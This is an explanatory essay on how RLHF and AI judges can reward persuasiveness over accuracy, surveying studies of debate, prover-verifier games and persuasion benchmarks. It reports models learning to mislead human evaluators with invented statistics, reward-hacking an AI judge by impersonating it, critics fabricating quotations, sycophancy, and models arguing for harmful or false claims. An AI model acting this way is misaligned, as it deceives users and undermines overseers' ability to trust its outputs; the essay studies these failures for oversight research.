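Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, using a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both. But accuracy doesn't have to fall, because correct answers can also be convincing.

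### Quality and gloss

Suppose the bridge campaign asks an AI model for 16 drafts of its letter and prints the one that test readers like best. Each draft's score is the sum of two parts:

approval = quality + gloss.

Quality is the approval a draft earns by being accurate and well reasoned, and gloss is the approval it earns in any other way, such as through a warm tone or an alarming photograph. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed across drafts, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for gloss.

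The variance of approval is then 1² + 2² = 5. Quality supplies 1 of the 5, so on average a fifth of any gain in approval is quality and four fifths is gloss. The best of 16 drafts scores about 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the gain in approval

1.766 × √5 ≈ 3.95.

About 0.79 of this comes from quality and 3.16 from gloss. The readers' favourite draft stands out mostly for its gloss, but it is also better reasoned than the average draft. Picking the highest-quality draft instead would have raised quality by 1.77, so choosing by approval captures a little under half of the possible improvement in quality.

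Quality falls only if there is a strong enough trade-off between the two parts. If their correlation is ρ, quality moves in the direction of its covariance with approval, which is

1² + ρ × 1 × 2 = 1 + 2ρ.

This is negative only when ρ is below −0.5. In general, the threshold is minus the standard deviation of quality divided by that of gloss. If quality varied more than gloss, the threshold would be below −1, and choosing by approval could never lower quality.

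| Correlation between quality and gloss | Gain in approval | Change in quality | Change in gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| −0.5 | 3.06 | 0 | +3.06 |
| −0.8 | 2.37 | −0.79 | +3.16 |

Approval rises in every row, so a campaign that looks only at approval can't tell whether its letters are getting better or worse.

Persuasiveness could trade off against accuracy because space is limited. In an article arguing for closing a bridge, for example, a photograph takes up room that the girder measurements need. Accuracy could also make the argument less persuasive, as when admitting that the bridge can be repaired makes the case for closure less exciting. But persuasiveness and accuracy could be positively correlated if people who check the facts carefully also write well.

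*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this result that doesn't assume normal distributions. The paper is about *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but its theorem applies to any trait of an answer. When someone picks the best of N answers by approval, a trait becomes more common if it covaries positively with an answer's approval rank raised to the power N − 1. As N grows, this covariance comes to depend only on the answers with the very highest approval.

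Whether accuracy rises or falls can therefore depend on how strongly one selects for approval. Suppose the 2% of drafts that readers like most contain exciting fabrications, the next 58% are accurate, and the 40% that readers like least are inaccurate and dull. A random draft is accurate 58% of the time. The better-liked of two drafts is accurate 80% of the time, because a dull draft is chosen only when both are dull. The best-liked of a hundred is accurate only 13% of the time, because a hundred drafts usually include at least one with an exciting fabrication. A developer who tested only mild selection would conclude that approval was a good guide to accuracy.

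### Approval without correctness

The best-known evidence of harm comes from small models that are now outdated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program.

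For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal.

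| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between the two answers. The evaluators were still making an effort after the model's training, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs.

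Almost all of the gain in approval came from answers becoming more convincing rather than more accurate. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics or with real sentences picked from the passage, and made arguments with fewer contradictions. Their programs became harder to read, which made evaluators more likely to rely on tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

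When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. So even models this small could give better answers than they did when trained for approval.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in how models use language: RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on political prompts it made weasel words about 10% more common and paltering (using true statements to mislead) and unverified claims about 4% more common. These modest increases are in the wording of the answers and don't show whether readers ended up with more false beliefs.

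The clearest recent demonstration uses an AI judge in place of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model's verdict as the main reward. The judge's approval rose throughout training. Accuracy on new problems also rose at first, while the model was winning approval mostly by solving the problems, but it peaked at about 73% and then fell, much as in the example of the hundred drafts.

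By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. A person would probably notice this, so the study is better evidence about the weaknesses of AI judges than about those of people. But its explanation of why training improves persuasiveness more than accuracy may apply to both. When the training used only a fifth of the problems, the skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the skill of solving them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge once will work on nearly any question, whereas mathematical knowledge is more specific to the problem.

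In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an article about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further and hypothesize that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit the judge's flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They added an opponent, and their experiments tested the hypothesis only on mathematics.

### When the persuader has an opponent

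Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that persuasive skill could help judges reach the truth. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of an AI model that could read the story debated each question over three rounds, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

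For comparison, the judge questioned a single "consultant", who argued for the correct answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

| | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To make debaters and consultants more persuasive, the researchers had models write up to 32 versions of each argument and used the one that another AI model predicted would be most persuasive. As persuasiveness increased, the AI judges became more accurate in debates, where an opponent could respond, but less accurate with consultants, who argued unopposed.

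One possible reason follows from the model of quality and gloss. Suppose both debaters earn 6 points for gloss, and the story gives the true side 3 points of evidence and the false side 1. A judge who accepts any consultant scoring above 5 will accept both. In a debate, the gloss cancels out and the true side wins 9 to 7. But if the false side can invent another 3 points of evidence, it wins 10 to 9, which is why the marked quotations matter. When the researchers had debaters argue without quotations, AI judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues point out that without a way to verify evidence, a debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

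Debates like these also test persuasion. Each debater argues both sides of every question and earns an Elo rating from its wins against other debaters. As in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Researchers can calculate this rating without knowing the correct answers. If they do know them, they can also rate each debater separately for arguing true and false answers. The gap between those two ratings, called the truth advantage, was larger for the more persuasive debaters in this study. However, the Elo rating measures how well a model wins against an informed rival, and a model with a low rating might still be very persuasive to someone who hears only its side.

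Khan and colleagues selected arguments but didn't train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate.

### Do opponents help without a hidden passage?

Most real questions don't come with a short text that settles them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, with no text for either side to quote. People had to choose which of two statements was correct, and 41.3% chose correctly before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they heard from a lone consultant instead, the figure went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

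Some of the improvement may only mean that the debate made people unsure, because random guessing would get 50% right. Even after the debate, people were much less accurate than Khan's human judges. The experiment also didn't compare more and less persuasive debaters, so it supports having an opponent but doesn't show that extra persuasive skill helps.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate seems to help only if the opponent knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

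In the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues added a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy then rose to about 75% and stayed there instead of falling. Training on the correct answers reached about 77%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap to that figure. The larger benefit was stability, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

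The critic also learned to persuade. The researchers had instructed it to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. It used bold type and capital letters, and complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. With no word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. In that setting, letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

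Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept some of this because they discard the critiques after training and keep only the solutions. But the same model wrote both, so the model that developers keep has also practised making spurious objections sound convincing. Nobody tested whether it would do so in ordinary conversation.

### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for being convincing only when it is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. The "helpful" prover got the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the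 researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the sneaky prover's latest ones.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution became quicker and more accurate at checking its work. By contrast, a prover trained only to be correct produced solutions that people struggled to follow. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, although the researchers warn that this part of the human testing may have been flawed.

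When the researchers rewarded only the verifier's approval, not correctness, accuracy eventually collapsed. They trained the next verifier on those failures, and in later rounds accuracy generally took longer to collapse. Some of the larger verifiers eventually lasted the whole training run without a collapse. A verifier that keeps learning from the tricks used against it is therefore harder to exploit than a fixed one, at least when someone can supply the right answers.

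The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct, a drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided this drop by dividing the work between two models. One solved the problem, and the other rewrote the solution to be easier to check while keeping the answer. Together they got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

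### Political and personal questions

There is no answer key for whether a town should close its bridge, so Kirchner's method can't reward a model for reaching the right conclusion. It could reward accurate claims about the girders, but a model can mislead people with accurate claims alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, it may be much harder for an AI judge to distinguish sound reasoning from merely plausible arguments.

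Debate can run without an answer key, so it applies more widely. An opponent of closure would have good reason to mention the repair that the campaign left out, and both sides could quote the engineer's report, which residents can look up. This should help residents understand the facts, but it can't establish that they have reached the correct view of how much risk is worth taking to avoid slower ambulances. On that question, the more skilful speaker may simply win. The two sides would also need persuaders of similar ability, because the effects of persuasive skill don't cancel out if the campaign has a much better model than its opponents.

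A person talking to a chatbot about politics usually hears from one persuader, as in Khan's consultancy, and has little time to check its claims, as in Wen's experiments. Those two warnings therefore apply to this setting more directly than the encouraging results do. The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the warnings, since choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

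Answers to personal questions are even harder to check. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her savings to her brother, who wants to open a restaurant, and makes clear that she wants to. The chatbot has only her account of him, and nobody argues the other side. She can rate the answer immediately, but she may not know for years whether it was good advice. If people in her position prefer answers that agree with them, the theorem by Shapira and colleagues predicts that training on their ratings will produce more agreement. A developer could check for this preference before training by sampling answers and testing whether those that agree with the user get higher ratings, and could then penalise agreement enough to stop it from increasing. But lending the money might be the right decision, and the developer can't tell in which conversations agreement was a mistake.

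## Do automated tests measure persuasion, reasoning or willingness?

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically test whether a model could talk someone into joining a terrorist group. Many researchers therefore use AI models in place of people. The resulting scores mix how well a model persuades with whether it complies when asked to persuade, and they rarely depend on how good its reasons are.

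### How an automated test works

In a typical test, the model being tested acts as the persuader, a second model plays the persuadee, and a judge or a fixed rule turns the conversation into a score. To test the bridge campaign's AI model, a researcher might instruct another model to play a resident who opposes closure, ask it to rate its support for closure from 1 to 5, let the two models exchange messages, and ask again. If the rating goes from 2 to 4, the persuader has gained two of the three points available and scores 0.67. Because no real residents took part, the score shows only how the second model responds.

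Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. GPT-4.1-mini served as the persuadee and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a test needed one. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched a ranking by general ability.

| Test | The model's task | What decides the score | Correlation with general ability |
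|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win the persuadee over to a social or political claim | Change in the persuadee's rating | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments for a speech | A judge's comparison with a justification by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intentions | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | A scoring model that learned from human judgements | 0.58 |
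| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing | Whether the persuadee says it and then fails to identify it | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Act as a con artist towards a persuadee who has $100 | Dollars handed over | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Whether the persuadee then gives that answer | −0.57 |
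| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other models | How many of them adopt it | Not analysed |

None of these scores depends on whether the model's reasons support its conclusion. A model could score as well on Subjective Opinion with an invented statistic as with a real one if the persuadee believed it. Dementaviciute and colleagues class some tests as rational persuasion and others as manipulation, based on whether the task requires the model to manipulate the persuadee, not on what the models wrote. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion although its prompt offers the persuader fifteen manipulative strategies.

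### Nine tests, seven winners

If the tests measured one general skill, they should rank the models in similar orders. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They excluded Mislead Debate because its results were too unreliable, partly due to a tight limit on message length. The average correlation between the other eight tests was 0.25. At that level, two tests would put a given pair of models in the same order roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

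The little agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models, which nearly every test ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models, but 0.00 among the five most advanced. Five is a small sample, and the tests might have agreed more on a different five. But the persuasiveness of these models matters most for judging risk, and the choice of test could largely decide which of them looks most dangerous. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

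Random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. When the researchers split each of the eight tests in half, the two halves produced similar model rankings, with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. But the rankings can depend heavily on the simulated persuadee's character. Reduce Meat uses one persona who is easy to persuade and one who is hard to persuade. The rankings from the two correlated at −0.30, so models that did well with one tended to do slightly worse with the other.

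### When declining looks like failing

Some of the disagreement arises because models refuse some tasks and not others. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. When they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the increase came from a few models that refused a whole task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and GPT-OSS-120B both refused nearly every round of MakeMePay.

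Models can also decline without refusing outright. In False Claim, each model writes eleven paragraphs of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to each of 120 factual questions, one paragraph per strategy, for a total of 1,320. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it. Counting both kinds of refusal, the models' refusal rates ranged from 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1) to 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models that declined more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.81).

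When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim, the models' ranking changed completely. GPT-5.6 Sol then convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. But it argued for the false claim in only about 36% of its paragraphs. If paragraphs correcting the falsehood never mislead anyone, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91 = 33%. A less skilful model that declined only 12% of the time and succeeded in 63% of its other attempts would score 0.88 × 0.63 = 55%. The overall scores would therefore rank the less skilful model higher.

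After the change, False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This is strong evidence that the original scores reflected willingness more than ability. The 91% may still overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability if the model declined the falsehoods that were hardest to defend.

Few researchers report enough for readers to remove refusals from the scores. Of the seven academic studies from which Dementaviciute and colleagues took tests, five don't mention refusals. A developer can also test a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less, but outside researchers usually have only the released version.

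### Persuasive or just capable?

The researchers measured each model's general ability by averaging its scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning and a test of following instructions. More capable models tended to score higher on all five rational persuasion tests, though the relationship for Benign Request was weak enough to be chance. The Subjective Opinion ranking was closer to the general ability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion test.

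Of the three reliable manipulation tests, only MakeMeSay initially produced scores that rose with the models' general ability. MakeMePay scores were unrelated to ability, and False Claim scores fell as ability rose because the more capable models declined the task more often. After the researchers removed the paragraphs in which models declined, False Claim scores also rose with ability.

A persuader has to understand the task and stay on the subject, so persuasion scores should correlate somewhat with general ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a large experiment on people in which bigger models were more persuasive mainly because they were better at basics such as staying on topic. A new model may therefore score higher only because it follows instructions better. When Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that general ability could predict, the correlation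 between two tests, Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, fell from 0.56 to −0.01. They therefore found no agreement between the two tests beyond what general ability could explain.

However, this adjustment can remove too much. If capable models persuade by finding better reasons, adjusting for general ability also removes part of their persuasive skill, much as adjusting for length can penalise a model for explaining its answer.

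The division between the two kinds of test is also tentative as an explanation of why the tests disagree, although the evidence that they disagree is much stronger. The five rational persuasion tests correlated at 0.56 on average, while the three manipulation tests correlated at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rest. But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, and with so many attempts, one grouping is likely to look meaningful by luck. The probability of a division this clear arising by chance was 0.036 for this grouping alone, and 0.39 after allowing for the other seventeen. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore call the pattern indicative.

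### Counting attempts

Kowal and colleagues measure willingness on its own. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, they instruct a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a separate model judges whether each message attempts this. The score doesn't depend on whether the user's mind changes. They doubt that AI models can stand in for people's beliefs, and they point out that an argument that fails with one listener may work on a more vulnerable one.

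The test has 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie, to incitement to serious crimes. The simulated user always begins by disagreeing, with a belief of at most 20 out of 100. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model argued for the harmless statements and many argued for the harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini, for example, tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in around 30% of cases on the worst topics. Further training on harmful examples removed nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals.

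These results go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later round of testing, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Willingness also varies by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always agreed to promote conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, so the near-zero rate for Claude models on extreme topics doesn't show that they are generally reluctant to mislead.

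A count of attempts has the opposite limitation to a persuasion score, because it doesn't distinguish clumsy attempts from skillful ones or honest arguments from fabricated ones.

### A debate that ends when someone gives in

Robinson and colleagues set out to compare persuasion with reasoning directly. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and AI models debate under Prakken's dialogue rules, and ran 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI configurations. GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each debated alone, as a team of cooperating agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

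The researchers ranked the debaters twice. For the "subjective" ranking, 3,234 people in the UK read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments, which produced 9,702 judgements. The "logical" ranking came from who won the debates. Both used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength *s* such that the probability of A beating B is

e^(*s*_A) ÷ (e^(*s*_A) + e^(*s*_B)).

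A debater whose strength is 1 higher than an opponent's should therefore win about 73% of the time.

The nine AI configurations took the top nine places in the subjective ranking. A student came first in the logical ranking but only fifteenth in the subjective one. The two AI systems that readers found most persuasive, both teams with a database, came thirteenth and fourteenth in the logical ranking. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Robinson and colleagues conclude that debaters who sound persuasive do not necessarily argue well, and that AI models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well.

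The published rankings support a weaker conclusion. In the subjective ranking, the AI configurations finished fifth on average and the students sixteenth. The AI's lead was smaller in the logical ranking, where the average places were eighth and about fourteenth. The best students could match the AI systems under the dialogue rules, but most could not.

It is also doubtful that the second ranking measures logic. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own. Each AI model judged whether it had done so, and GPT-4o judged this for the students from what they wrote. If nobody gave in within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw and each side received half a win. A debater who never gives in can therefore never do worse than a draw. If four of its ten opponents give in and the other six debates are draws, it scores 4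 + 6 × 0.5 = 7 wins. A better debater that wins six debates and gives in during the other four scores 6.

The logical ranking may thus partly measure reluctance to concede, which is a kind of willingness. Conceding is sometimes reasonable, and a model that has learned to be agreeable may concede too readily. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing their results with a neutral adjudicator's verdicts. They could also use Prakken's method of working out who is ahead before anyone concedes.

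Other features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. It covered only one topic, the models are now old, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. Many pairs of debaters never met. For example, Mistral Medium working alone came second in the logical ranking without debating any people. The two rankings also rest on different material, because the readers saw four turns and the dialogue rules applied to whole debates. A debater could therefore impress readers in the middle of an argument and lose it at the end without any conflict between style and logic.

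The readers often disagreed about individual excerpts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19). But nearly every political, age and sex group ranked the debaters in almost the same order as the whole sample did. So the subjective ranking is probably a stable measure of which debaters sound persuasive to British readers, but nobody measured whether those readers changed their minds.

### Judges who like formatting

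A neutral AI adjudicator would have its own problems, including a likely bias toward formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human readers preferred it 57% of the time on average, so the AI judges were probably not just responding to better readability, although both samples were small.

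*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of a model's knowledge. Wu and Aji found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They proposed scoring each quality separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' assessments.

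AI judges are also poor at predicting which arguments change minds. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all now outdated, on pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view, according to the poster, and the other had not. When the models scored each reply without seeing the original post, they picked the successful one only 54% to 57% of the time. Seeing the post helped, and the best method, which analysed six persuasion strategies one at a time, reached 61% to 65%. When the models saw both replies together, they tended to choose the second one whatever it contained.

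Public rankings of AI models have the same problem with human voters, and several now correct for style by adding terms for features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that model A gives longer answers than model B and wins 64% of the votes between them, which corresponds to a difference in strength of 0.58. If the extra length accounts for 0.40 of that difference, as estimated from the full set of votes, the remaining 0.18 means that A would be expected to win 54% of votes if their answers were equally long.

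Li and colleagues introduced this correction for length and formatting on Chatbot Arena, and Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to the preferences of AI judges, which brought an automated ranking closer to the votes on Chatbot Arena. This helps predict votes, but style sways voters too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the ranking measures quality better.

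Arena, which publishes the Chatbot Arena ranking, warns that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. The correction also covers only the features that someone thought to include, so the corrected ranking still reflects everything else that voters liked, which could be sound reasoning or a confident manner.

### One advocate or two?

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tests the same AI judges when they hear one side of a case and when they hear both. Hearing both sides requires a judge to choose between opposing arguments, whereas a judge who hears only one can be persuaded without evaluating anything. The cases were 15 appeals, mostly recent, from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI advocates of differing skill wrote arguments for each side.

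In the two-sided test, each AI judge read the facts and an argument for each side, written by different advocates. Each advocate's side was random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would favour each advocate half the time. In the one-sided test, the judge first decided the case from the facts alone, then read an argument for the opposite result. The researchers also repeated some of the two-sided trials with the parties in reverse order. The table shows three of the 20 judges.

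| AI judge | Two sides: how often the more successful advocate won | One side: how often the judge switched | Two sides: how often reversing the order changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 93% | 26% |

Gemini and GPT-5-nano look equally hard to sway in the first column, but for different reasons, as the other columns show. Gemini usually kept its own view. GPT-5-nano was persuaded by almost any argument presented alone, and when two were presented, its verdict changed with their order slightly more often than if it had chosen at random. It seems it could not tell the advocates apart. Qwen was the easiest of the three to persuade in both tests, but its two-sided result suggests that it could distinguish between the arguments with some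 consistency.

A one-sided test can also measure deference to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of cases when it read the facts and the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% when a user replied to its earlier decision with the same argument. Most of the automated persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared use a single persuader, so a high score on one of them may depend on how readily the simulated persuadee defers.

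The choice of judge can determine which kind of argument appears to work. When one advocate made more separate arguments than the other, Qwen3-8B with reasoning sided with that advocate 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget did so only 43% of the time. Making more arguments would therefore seem to help if a researcher used Qwen as the simulated persuadee, and to hurt if they used Gemini.

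The judge has to evaluate the two cases to choose between them, but may be evaluating something other than legal reasoning. The cases have no agreed correct answer, and the researchers selected the advocates for how persuasive they had been in preliminary trials, so a "stronger" advocate is one that tends to win. Psychologists chose "strong" arguments in a similar way, by pretesting them. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on only 100, when guessing would produce agreement on about 90. Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. A researcher could test whether the AI judges were responding to legal reasoning by planting a misquoted statute in the winning advocate's argument and seeing whether the verdict changes.

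## Is persuasion by good arguments a risk?

If researchers could show that an AI model changes minds only by giving true and relevant reasons, some writers would welcome the result, because the model leaves people to judge for themselves. Others would still worry about what the persuasion leads to and who controls it, or would want to know what the model had left out.

Two messages about the bridge help compare these views. The first, a brief for a town councillor, is the campaign's memo without its paragraph on the repair. Every sentence is true and relevant, but the councillor won't learn that the bridge can be repaired. The second is a leaflet meant to frighten parents by having them picture tomorrow's school bus crossing two girders that have lost a third of their thickness. It also mentions the repair and the ambulance delay. The fear is well founded, because the bridge can no longer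 safely carry buses.

### Respect for a person's judgement

El-Sayed and colleagues think the method of persuasion matters in itself. People who offer reasons treat the listener as someone able to weigh them. Manipulators wrong the listener by failing to do this, even if the attempt fails or the listener ends up better off. It remains a wrong even when other considerations outweigh it.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. As Jones and Bergen summarise their view, people who change their minds through open argument understand why they did so and can stand by the new belief. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played".

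The councillor would probably feel played if she heard about the repair a week after voting for closure. If the campaigners hid it on purpose, the brief fails this test. The brief is harder to classify under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions. It supplies relevant facts, as rational persuasion should. They count misrepresenting information as a form of manipulation, but it is debatable whether leaving out one fact does that.

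The leaflet is less manipulative than it might seem. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, so a fear that matches the danger need not be manipulative. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna gives a similar example, an imagined film about factory farming with almost no narration. The film gives viewers moral reasons without stating them, and viewers who change their minds because of what they see are as rational as readers persuaded by a formal argument.

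An evaluator who cares about how a model persuades would measure how often it uses manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight of them, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A judge that flagged every frightening sentence would flag the leaflet but not the brief, even though the leaflet contains more of what readers need to know. The judge would need the engineer's report to check whether the fear was justified and whether the brief had left anything out.

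### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding from the 2025 political experiments that facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques such as moral appeals. He concludes that AI models have no magic words and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. He also expects people to hear from the other side and to stop trusting models that push lies. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and this has not let them persuade everyone of whatever they like.

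Stafford considers a darker possibility, in which political rivals race to find facts that suit them, invent them when they can't find any, and then try to take over the institutions that produce facts. He thinks this already happens to some extent, but that enough trust and agreement remain to limit the damage.

The experiments support only part of his optimism. People will stop trusting a lying model only if they discover the lies, and the participants barely noticed false claims. Voters may not learn for years, if ever, whether a political claim was true.

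Stafford compares the lower accuracy of the more persuasive models to "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of talk produced without regard for the truth.

### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk bases a theory of manipulation on a similar idea. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he argues that influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect and the persuader didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. He originally called this carelessness, but now prefers "indifference" because manipulators often plan very carefully.

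Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. House buyers may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies. Customers may see that a company has made its subscription tiresome to cancel, and still give up trying to cancel. He also objects that defining manipulation as hidden makes victims responsible for uncovering it, when regulators should be dealing with the manipulators.

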